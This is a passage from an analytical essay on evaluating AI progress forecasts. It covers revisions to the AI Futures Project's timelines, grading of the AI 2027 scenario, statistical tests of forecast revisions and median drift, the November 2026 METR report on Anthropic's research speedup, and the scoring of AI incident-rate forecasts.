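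That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo guessed many of the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. A doubling time of 3.5 months puts the milestone in November 2027. Keeping five months but starting from a current uplift of 1.04, which he treated as roughly the lowest plausible value, puts it in the spring of 2030. The forecasters tried to choose their inputs without looking at the results, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output first. They acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views.

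Replacing the anchor is a change of structure, but the August revision contained other kinds of change too:

- The forecasters corrected an approximation that ignored how much AI was already speeding up research. Left in place, it would have made the automated coder arrive too early.
- Lifland raised two parameters for how quickly AI improves at choosing research directions, citing an evaluation that its makers had not yet published.
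- The model now allows for the time needed to retrain a system with better algorithms, which slows progress after the automated coder.
- The forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The last item changes the question being forecast. The project's documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for government action and other deliberate slowdowns, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. If a forecaster's earlier median included such delays, removing them would make the date earlier even if their views on AI hadn't changed. The project edited its documentation to match the new definition, so an evaluator needs an archived copy to see the old wording.

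Because these changes push the forecast in different directions, large effects may cancel and leave a small net effect. Kokotajlo gave a separate figure for only one change to his own forecast. He moved his date for the automated coder forward by one month to account for how closely events had followed AI 2027.

### November 2026

The project's next revision, on 10 November, was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

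The headline milestone had changed from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, so the new headline can't be compared with those of April and August. Kokotajlo had also forecast the new milestone in August, and his median for it had since moved forward by at least a year.

The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these two figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is close to 2 to the power 0.8. Under the August forecasts, the probability of a multiple of at least 1.7 in November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters.

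They then approximated the first step of the procedure by keeping the old model and its parameter distributions but selecting the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The new data alone moved the date by nearly two years from Kokotajlo's August median.

Selecting simulations in this way also works partly like a credibility formula. The selected simulations have faster-growing parameters than the rest, so the data changes the assumptions by as much as the forecaster's stated uncertainty allows. But a filter set at 1.7 treats METR's estimate as exact, although METR's range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, if AI still accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it contributes a factor of about 1.2. The project also used 1.2 for May, so in that case AI's contribution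 would not have grown in six months. When the forecasters required the simulations to match 1.2 in May as well as 1.7 in November, the predicted dates became later.

A better method would weight each simulation by how well it fits METR's whole range. An outsider would find those weights hard to choose without the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called that evidence proprietary, according to Mother Jones. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

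The filter can't test whether the model itself was wrong, because it only selects among futures that the model already allowed. A result with a 4% probability should make a forecaster take that possibility seriously. Suppose Kokotajlo had given a 10% chance to some other model in which a multiple of 1.7 was as likely as not. After METR's report, that chance would rise to

(0.1 × 0.5)/(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 58%.

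Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in both the parameters and the structure of their model, but they described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. An evaluator therefore can't yet say how much of the revision came from each.

Their simpler extrapolations give some idea of how much the forecast depends on the model's structure. Extending the recent growth in AI's research skill in a straight line put the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gave late 2027, and extending reported gains in labour productivity gave mid-2028. With the filtered model's forecast of February 2027 included, the range is about 16 months, but the methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their rough agreement on 2027 shouldn't count as several independent confirmations.

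Some of the revision may be a delayed reaction to older evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks much of the movement after METR's report looks like people making updates they should have made earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The August revision gives his criticism some support. The forecasters already had an Anthropic survey from April with an average reported speedup of 4, which Kokotajlo had discounted to 2. If Kokotajlo now trusts such reports more, that part of the revision comes from a changed assumption about old data. But he had good reason to discount what employees said about their own productivity, and METR's estimate came from outside the company.

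An evaluator could separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of changed weights by rerunning the August model with only the evidence that existed on 16 August, weighted as the forecasters would weight it now. The forecasters would need to publish those weights and date each piece of evidence.

The evaluator should also rerun the model with evidence the forecasters didn't use, such as the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's time horizons on real work. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed, so his findings and METR's may both be correct, but for different companies. On its own, the OpenAI data would probably have moved the forecast to a later date, and the evaluator should list it on a separate line from the METR report.

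## Grading scenarios that state no probabilities

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems automate programming in early 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors published probabilities elsewhere, but the story contains none, so an evaluator can't compute a Brier or log score for it. The evaluator can still compare its dated statements with what happened.

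In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland largely agreed that AI 2027 was meant to be roughly right about the date, the shape of the trajectory and the general amount of upheaval, and that many of its concrete details were individually unlikely. This is a fair position. If a story contains 20 independent details, each with a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is below one in a thousand, and the author should expect about six errors. But a reader who doesn't know the 70% figure can't tell whether six errors is a good result.

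### The pace multiplier

For quantities, the AI Futures Project calculates a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed that the scenario depicted. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. If the scenario has a quantity rising from a to b by some date, and the real value on that date is x, then

pace multiplier = (x − a)/(b − a).

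AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the actual best was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1. The multiplier, which is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, is therefore 2.5/13, or 0.19.

When growth isn't a straight line, it is better to compare how long the scenario and reality took to reach the same level. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI did so in October. Dividing the scenario's time by the actual time gives a multiplier between about 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the days chosen within those months. Lifland gave the project's own figure as 0.44 in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

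*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, judged the same benchmark prediction very differently, calling it remarkably close because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September, three points short and a month late. It measured the distance to the target, whereas the multiplier measures how much of the predicted gain occurred. It also gives Opus 4.1 a score of 80% instead of 74.5%, probably because Anthropic also publishes higher scores from runs that use extra computing power. Using 80% raises the multiplier from 0.19 to 0.62. AI 2027 didn't specify which kind of run it meant.

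### The February 2026 grading

In February 2026 the project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, using data up to the end of 2025. Its main estimate was that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the pace depicted in the scenario. This figure ranged from 58% to 66% depending on how the project combined the categories. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

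The gap comes largely from computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. An average over predictions gives compute almost half the weight, while an average over categories gives it the same weight as any other category. If compute growth had been exactly on schedule, the other eight predictions would have averaged only 0.53.

The project prefers categories because its main uncertainty is what capabilities a given amount of compute will produce, and it can track capabilities directly. Another reason to use categories is that the seven compute predictions depend on many of the same investments and chip supplies, so they provide much less evidence than seven independent trials would. But if categories are weighted equally, one that rests on a single rough guess counts as much as one with several measurements. Taking the median over predictions reduces the influence of extreme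 results, such as the one grade of 17%.

A category average can also hide large differences between the measures in it. Revenue and valuation together scored 80%, and since valuation scored 44%, revenue must have scored about 116%. The type of average matters too. At a pace of 0.44, growth takes 2.27 times as long as depicted, and at 1.16 it takes 0.86 times as long. These times average 1.57, which corresponds to a pace of 0.64, not 0.80. Averaging the times makes more sense if the aim is to predict a delay.

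To turn a multiplier into a date, the project stretches the scenario's calendar. AI 2027 began in April 2025, or 2025.25, and had AI automate coding around the start of 2027, so

new date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/multiplier.

| Multiplier | Source of the figure | Coding automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Categories | December 2027 |
| 0.75 | Mean of predictions | August 2027 |
| 0.84 | Median of predictions | May 2027 |

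The choice of weights alone moves the date by seven months. The calculation also assumes that one multiplier applies to the whole scenario, including the part that hasn't happened yet, but the project expected compute and staff to grow more slowly later. Allowing for this slower growth moved its estimate of the period between automated coding and superintelligence from late 2027–mid-2029 to mid-2028–mid-2030.

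A reader of Second Thoughts raised a more basic objection. AI 2027 depicts fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and being right about the ordinary progress doesn't make the leap likely. Lifland expects some evidence about the leap to appear beforehand, but he thinks interpreting it will take care. A good grade for 2025 is therefore mostly evidence about the trends the scenario extended, and only weak evidence about the later events it depicts.

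### The time-horizon curve

The February grading gave two multipliers for METR's 80% time horizon, 1.04 and 0.66. Both used the same observations, adjusted for METR's larger task suite. The 1.04 comes from comparing them with a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, chosen from the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. The 0.66 comes from comparing them with the published curve. After nine months, the real time horizon was roughly at the level that the published curve had reached after six months.

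In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, found that the published curve did not come from the model. The curve's caption described each doubling of the time horizon as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The first version also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest AI models. Lifland then compared the curve with simulations that matched the story's date and agreed that it didn't represent them.

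If each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before, and the first takes T months, the horizon becomes infinite after T/α months. With the model's initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and before any allowance for AI speeding up research, this happens after 45 months at 10% and 30 months at 15%. The two settings hardly differ in the first nine months, giving about 2.1 and 2.2 doublings. The percentage therefore explains little of the gap between 1.04 and 0.66, which must come mainly from the curve's other settings. Those settings were unpublished, as titotal complained.

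The record of what AI 2027 told its readers should show 0.66, because people saw the published curve and judged new AI models against it. Kokotajlo himself had cited a new model's result as consistent with AI 2027's prediction because it lay near that curve. The relevant grade for deciding whether the forecasting model's assumptions need changing is 1.04. That grade doesn't confirm the model's median forecast, however, because the authors chose the trajectory behind it from the simulations with an early arrival date.

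### AI's contribution to research speed

The 17% grade was for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up research on AI software. Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied on Second Thoughts that the grade was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting value, so it does not mean that progress was a sixth as fast as predicted. They published AI 2027 before METR released its experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. They later concluded that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than they thought, and that it had only reached about their original starting value by the end of 2025.

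Here is an invented example of how that can produce 17%. A scenario starts with an uplift of 1.30 and predicts 1.60 nine months later. Its authors now believe the uplift was 1.05 at the start and 1.35 at the end.

- Against the old starting value, uplift rose by 0.05 instead of 0.30, a pace of 0.17.
- Against the revised value, it rose by the predicted 0.30, a pace of 1.

Uplift is still 0.25 below the scenario's level, which at this rate of growth is a delay of seven and a half months. It would be a mistake to put 0.17 into the calendar formula, which would delay automated coding until 2035, because a wrong starting level causes a fixed delay, while a wrong growth rate causes one that keeps growing. The AI Futures Project said that its treatment of uplift was arguably too harsh. That seems right for the forecast of growth, but the forecast of the level was wrong. An evaluator should report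 the two errors separately.

### The August 2026 regrading

In August the project put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Some or all of the apparent rise from February's headline figure of 65% could come from comparing different averages, because the February data had already given 75% and 84% when averaged over individual predictions.

There was also real news, as AI companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and by the spring Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, up from 44%. He relied partly on prices in private share trading, which put the leading companies at about the $1 trillion that AI 2027 depicted for April 2026. Official funding rounds alone put OpenAI at $852 billion, which gives a multiplier of 0.87 on a logarithmic scale from the original $300 billion.

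Lifland and colleagues had also changed the grading. They removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, skipped a prediction about the largest Chinese company's compute because they had too little data, and split uplift into separate figures for public and internal AI systems. Removing the benchmark predictions probably raised the average. If 15 predictions average 0.75 and one of them is the 0.19 for SWE-bench Verified, dropping it raises the average to 0.79 even if AI progress is the same. Removing compute predictions that were on schedule would have lowered the average, so the net effect is unclear.

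Dropping old predictions is reasonable when measuring how fast AI is moving now, but a track record has to keep them because later progress doesn't undo a missed deadline. The project could determine how much of the rise came from new data and how much from new rules by applying February's rules to the August data and August's rules to the February data. Insurers similarly separate the effect of new deaths from the effect of new assumptions.

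The largest error in August was about how much the public would care about AI, which the project had measured with a survey that showed no progress. In the comments on the post, one author suggested that perhaps this category should have been excluded, since public awareness doesn't make AI capabilities grow faster or slower. The argument is sound, but it came after the category had scored badly, and excluding it would have made the forecast dates earlier. A commenter who thought the prediction had failed in spirit too proposed grading it separately, outside the timeline calculation, which would keep the miss on record without distorting the date.

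### Hit rates

Many forecasters count how many of their predictions came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Partials got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved.

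| Edition | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Half credit for partials | Full credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All, 2018–2025 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The credit given to partly correct predictions determines whether the forecasters did worse with the 2025 edition than with the 2024 one. Half credit is a convention, and it gives a near miss the same score as a prediction about the wrong company.

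The 48% hit rate can't show whether the forecasters were calibrated, because the published record doesn't show how confident they were. If they thought each prediction had a 50% chance, they should have expected 34 or 35 hits, and the actual 33 is almost perfect. If they thought each had an 80% chance, they should have expected 55, and the shortfall is more than six standard deviations if we treat the predictions as independent.

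A hit rate also rewards easy predictions. One forecaster might make ten predictions that everybody considers 90% likely and get nine right. Another might make ten that everybody else considers 10% likely, give each a 40% chance and get four right. The first has a hit rate of 90% but has added nothing to the common view. The second has a hit rate of 40% but a Brier score of 0.24, which is better than the 0.33 the common view would have scored. The State of AI Report acknowledges that it would score well by predicting that nothing unusual will happen, and says that most of its own predictions are of unlikely events. They may be, but nobody can calculate how much credit the forecasters deserve without a probability for each prediction from a crowd or a market, recorded at the time.

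Scorecards are harder to interpret when most of the deadlines lie ahead. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. The scorecard rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Predictions that are on track in 2026 can still fail, so neither three out of four nor three out of eight is a hit rate. The prediction graded clearly wrong was that open-source models would fade, but it was right if the essay meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, so readers can check whether later verdicts follow those rules.

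### Self-grading and rules fixed in advance

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant, which helps with vague passages but also makes it easy to be generous. AI 2027's authors judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. One was that AI would offer substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons, and they cited as evidence the higher risk levels that OpenAI and Anthropic had assigned to their models. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that Anthropic had only said it could not rule out the need for its stricter safeguards, which is a much weaker claim. The authors also listed a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, but acknowledged that this was an easy prediction because it was already true when they published it.

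They weren't always lenient. They graded the SWE-bench prediction more harshly than the outside grader did, and they recorded that the leading American companies were zero to two months apart, whereas the story had them three to nine months apart. Using an outside grader doesn't guarantee rigour either. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, read almost like a "basically reasonable history" of the following years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post and co-authored AI 2027, gave no rules for checking that verdict.

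One prediction in AI 2027 shows why such rules matter. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's in mid-2026. One version of the August post cites an analysis that puts the real gap at about seven months, and another version puts it at about four. Both call the prediction basically right. Either verdict may be fair, but AI 2027 didn't say how large an error would be acceptable.

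Writers can avoid most of these disputes by publishing a grading sheet with their scenario. Besides the details that any forecast record needs, the sheet would list each quantity's scale and its weight in the average, and define a partial grade for each event. Two people who didn't write the scenario could then grade it separately and publish their disagreements.

Adding probabilities takes little extra work. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) makes two predictions in each of five areas, including video and mathematics. One is a task it gives AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and the other is a harder task with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should come true. Ten predictions can reveal only a large error in the probabilities, and two AI models did much of the interim grading, which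 somebody would need to check. But the predictions have Brier scores, which the far longer and more detailed *AI 2027* does not.

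## Testing a series of revisions before the outcome is known

An evaluator may have to wait nine years to score a forecast about 2035. But if the forecaster revises the same probability every few months, the evaluator can test the series of revisions much sooner.

### Why the average revision should be zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028, but expects to say 40% by spring. The forecaster should say 40% now, because they already know whatever makes the rise likely.

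The forecaster can still expect to learn something. Say a report due next month has a 25% chance of being alarming. The forecaster would go to 60% after an alarming report and to 20% after a reassuring one. The weighted average of these two forecasts is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.30, which is today's figure. Mathematicians call a series a martingale if its expected next value always equals its current value. *Divisible Updating*, a paper in economic theory, lists this among the properties of Bayesian updating, which means revising beliefs according to how likely the evidence would be under each possibility.

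Only the average revision has to be zero, so the most likely direction can be quite predictable. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, its probability over the next ten years is 18.3%. After a year without one, nine years remain and the probability falls to 16.6%. The forecaster has a 98% chance of making that small cut, balanced by a 2% chance of jumping to 100%. A critic who saw eight small cuts in a row might wrongly accuse the forecaster of updating too slowly.

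A period without a large jump in AI progress is also evidence, and a forecaster who had given such a jump some probability should lower that probability afterward. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress turned out somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without any very large jump.

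### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test that compares how much a probability moved with how much the forecaster's uncertainty fell. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the forecaster updates correctly, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

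On average, the squared revision equals the fall in uncertainty. Let p be today's probability and P the next one, which varies but averages p. The average of (P − p)² is then the average of P² minus p². Uncertainty is p(1 − p) today and P(1 − P) after the revision, so it falls by p − p² − P + P². Because P averages p, those two terms cancel on average, which again leaves the average of P² minus p². The equality also holds for a longer series, where the evaluator adds up the squared revisions and the falls in uncertainty.

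Here is a forecaster who goes from 30% to 50%, 40% and 70%, after which the event happens.

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total so far | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 to 1 (the event happens) | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| Final total | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

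After three revisions, the forecast has moved a good deal, but the forecaster is exactly as uncertain as at the start, since 0.3 × 0.7 and 0.7 × 0.3 are both 0.21. This would suggest overreaction if the test stopped there. When the event happens, almost all of the excess movement disappears. If it hadn't happened, the final excess would have been 0.42.

A single series of revisions proves very little. Even a forecaster who stayed at 30% until the answer arrived would end with an excess of 0.28 if the event happened and −0.12 if it didn't. If the 30% was right, the standard deviation of the excess is 0.18, so an excess of 0.14 on one question is unremarkable. An average excess of 0.14 over 100 independent questions would be remarkable, because a standard deviation of about 0.2 per question gives a standard error of 0.02, and 0.14 is seven times that. But AI questions share much of the same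 news, so a hundred of them would count as far fewer than 100 independent ones.

A positive average suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news or that the forecasts fluctuate without new information. Someone who switches between 40% and 45% every week accumulates 0.13 of movement in a year without learning anything. A negative average suggests that the forecaster reacts too little to news.

The same person can have both faults. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster who reacts too much to each month's benchmark scores and too little to a major report could therefore have an average excess near zero. It makes sense to test revisions after major reports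 separately if there is enough data and the publication dates were known in advance.

The test can also miss revisions that follow a predictable pattern. A forecaster who climbs from 10% to 100% in nine equal steps has a movement of 0.09 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.09, so the excess is zero, even though the next step was easy to guess by the sixth or seventh. The excess on each revision equals (1 − 2p) times the change, where p is the forecast before the revision. Steps towards 50% therefore raise the excess and steps away from 50% lower it, and in this climb the two cancel. To detect such a pattern, the evaluator has to check whether one revision predicts the next.

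### Revisions that predict later revisions

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Nobody can check that in full, so he tested the weaker condition that forecasters make full use of their own past forecasts. If they do, their earlier revisions will not be correlated with their later revisions or their final errors. In 50 of his 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, the correlation between revisions was positive, so forecasters who had just raised a number tended to raise it again.

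An evaluator can run this test by regressing each revision on the previous one. If the forecaster always moves the same fraction of the way from the published number to what the evidence supports, a slope of 0.4 means that fraction is 60%. A rise of ten points will then be followed, on average, by rises of 4 points, 1.6 points and so on, bringing the total to nearly 17. The forecaster should have made the whole change at once.

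A crowd's forecast can have a positive slope even if every member updates perfectly. If only a third of the members return each month, the average takes months to absorb a piece of news.

Repeated moves in one direction may also come from a run of news in that direction. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, which the AI Futures Project publishes, moved later three times from April 2025 to January 2026 and then earlier three times by November 2026. In four of the five consecutive pairs, both revisions went the same way. If a coin toss decided the direction of each revision, at least four pairs would match 19% of the time, so the series is no real evidence of slow updating.

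With so few revisions, the reasons for them are more informative than the correlation. If each revision responds to information that was unavailable at the previous one, the forecaster probably received a run of news. If a revision relies on evidence the forecaster already had, slow updating is more likely. At each revision, the evaluator can also ask what probability the forecaster expects, on average, to hold three months later. If that probability differs from the current one, the forecaster has found an inconsistency without outside help.

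### Why median dates drift

These tests are for probabilities, but AI forecasters mostly publish median dates, which can move predictably even when the forecaster does everything right.

Consider a milestone with a constant yearly hazard of 0.10, so that its chance of arriving in the next short interval is always the same if it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it is still missing after t years is e^(−0.1t), which falls to one half at

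t = ln 2/0.10 = 6.9 years.

At the start of 2026 the median wait is 6.9 years, so the median date is December 2032. If the milestone doesn't arrive in 2026, the median wait is still 6.9 years at the start of 2027, and the median date becomes December 2033. The median date moves a year later for each year the milestone doesn't arrive, even though the forecaster hasn't changed any assumption.

The probability of arrival by a fixed date is easier to interpret. For the end of 2030, it starts at 39% and should fall to 33% if 2026 passes without an arrival, even if the forecaster's view hasn't changed. If the forecaster says 25% instead, the other eight points come from a change of view.

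Some forecasts drift more slowly. The AGI forecaster whose year-by-year probabilities appeared in the section on recording forecasts had a median at the end of 2029. If 2026 passes without AGI, the same probabilities imply a median in about March 2030, only three months later. But if 2027 also passes without AGI, the median moves by more than a year, to about May 2031, because the forecaster had considered 2027 the most likely year.

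Metaculus asks when the first "weakly general AI" will arrive, meaning a single system that passes tests ranging from a form of Turing test to an old video game. Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast moved from April 2027 to August 2028. A shift of 16 months in 11 months looks like growing pessimism about AI progress.

With a constant hazard, waiting alone would have moved the date by 11 months, to March 2028, leaving five months to explain. The change looks like this as a probability of arrival by the end of 2027:

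| Forecast | Probability by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 63% |
| July 2026, if only time had passed | 45% |
| July 2026, from the new median | 38% |

Under this assumption, 18 of the 25 points come from waiting and seven from a change of view. But the real forecast may not have had a constant hazard, and the split depends heavily on the forecast's shape. Suppose that in August 2025 the crowd gave a 30% chance to arrival before July 2026 and a 35% chance to arrival after August 2028. Once the first period had passed without arrival, the chance of arrival after August 2028 would be 0.35/0.70, or one half. The old forecast would then imply the new median without any change of view. If the crowd had instead given only a 10% chance to arrival in the first period, the old forecast would imply a median of roughly September 2027, and a change of view would explain most of the shift.

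An evaluator therefore can't tell from the two medians whether the crowd became more pessimistic, and needs the full distribution from August 2025. Even then, part of the change could come from different people answering the question, or from doubts about whether anyone will run the required tests.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates much earlier after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives some of the measurements behind METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled in speed. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees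 who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland and colleagues said that METR's figures, if correct, put the speedup from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They also said the recent pace was a strong reason to expect earlier dates even if AI didn't speed up progress any further. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. That view is unusual even among people who fear such risks.

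Zvi considered much of this movement overdue. He argued that anyone who made a major revision because of METR's report must have made a mistake before it, and that he needed only minor changes. He also asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

His general rule is too strong. The forecaster who went from 30% to 60% after an alarming report made no mistake, because the report had only a 25% chance of being alarming. If that chance had been 60%, the average of the possible future probabilities would have been 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, and the forecaster should have been at 44% before the report. Whether the November revisions were late therefore depends on how likely METR's finding should have looked in October.

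Zvi has some good evidence that it should have looked fairly likely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Its system card for a Haiku model had put the growth in benchmark scores at about 1.7 times the old rate, so METR's 1.9 was a modest increase. Zvi also cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on how much of its research is done by AI and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

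Anthropic's own wording in August was less clear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. An outsider who read only the public sentence could reasonably have guessed 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That is evidence about what was true in July, but METR had access to private data that other forecasters lacked.

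Outsiders also had a reason to discount Anthropic's claims, because fast progress makes a company look more valuable and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's report provided an outside check, with results from unreleased models and a judgement that AI itself had caused most of the acceleration. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

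A substantial revision was justified in November, but some of it probably came late. The August model had put the chance of a 1.7 speedup below 4%. That looked too low once Anthropic had published its higher estimates, and the forecasters could have raised it before METR reported. That doesn't mean they should have moved all the way to 2027.

Forecasters may also have moved too far. Zvi worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. Chan and Huamani report that METR acknowledged it could be overstating the acceleration, because the speedup might be limited to tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading, or because Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is therefore unclear whether forecasters had strong evidence, to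 which people usually underreact, or weaker evidence, to which they usually overreact.

Later revisions may help show whether the forecasters moved too far or not far enough. If they overreacted, they should on average move part of the way back in 2027. If they underreacted, they should keep moving their forecasts earlier. If they were late to correct but corrected fully, their later revisions would show no pattern. Even a dozen reversals would count as little more than one trial, because the forecasters were all reacting to the same report.

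According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, so METR may publish more findings. Forecasters could make the next dispute easier to settle by writing down, before the next report, how likely they think METR is to find a speedup below 1.5, between 1.5 and 2.5, or above 2.5. For each case, they could also write down the probability they would give to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. If the average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each case is, differs from their current probability, they should revise the current one before METR publishes.

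## Scoring forecasts of AI incidents and danger thresholds

Forecasts of harm from AI are harder to score than forecasts of capability, because the outcome depends on more than how dangerous the systems are. A public count of AI incidents rises when more people use AI or journalists report more of its failures. And the company that built a model usually decides whether it has reached a dangerous level of capability.

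### Incident rates

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. To compare two years fairly, an evaluator needs a measure of exposure, the amount of AI use that could have led to incidents, such as hours of use or the number of tasks that AI agents attempted. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Since many incidents never become public,

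recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × share recorded.

Suppose that in one year the use of AI triples, the number of incidents per hour of use falls by 40%, and the share of incidents that are recorded rises from 10% to 15%. The recorded count is then 3 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.7 times as high. A forecaster who expected AI to become more dangerous would seem to have been right, even though each hour of use had become safer.

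With a good measure of exposure, an evaluator could calculate actual-to-expected ratios as insurers do. But AI companies publish little about usage, and hours of chatbot use are a poor measure of exposure to self-driving car accidents. Revenue is a crude substitute. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8 times in 2025, and if prices fell, usage grew by more.

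### Why incident counts vary so much

The Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent, but AI incidents often share a cause. One faulty update can harm users in many places, and one criminal group can use the same AI tool on many victims. If λ is the expected number of causes in a year and K is the number of incidents each cause produces, the yearly count has mean λE[K] and variance λE[K²], where E means the average. Statisticians call variance above the Poisson level overdispersion.

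| How an expected 200 incidents arise | Standard deviation | Distance of a count of 260 from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 causes with one incident each | 14 | 4.2 standard deviations |
| 40 causes with five each | 32 | 1.9 |
| 150 causes with one each, plus on average one cause with 50 | 51 | 1.2 |

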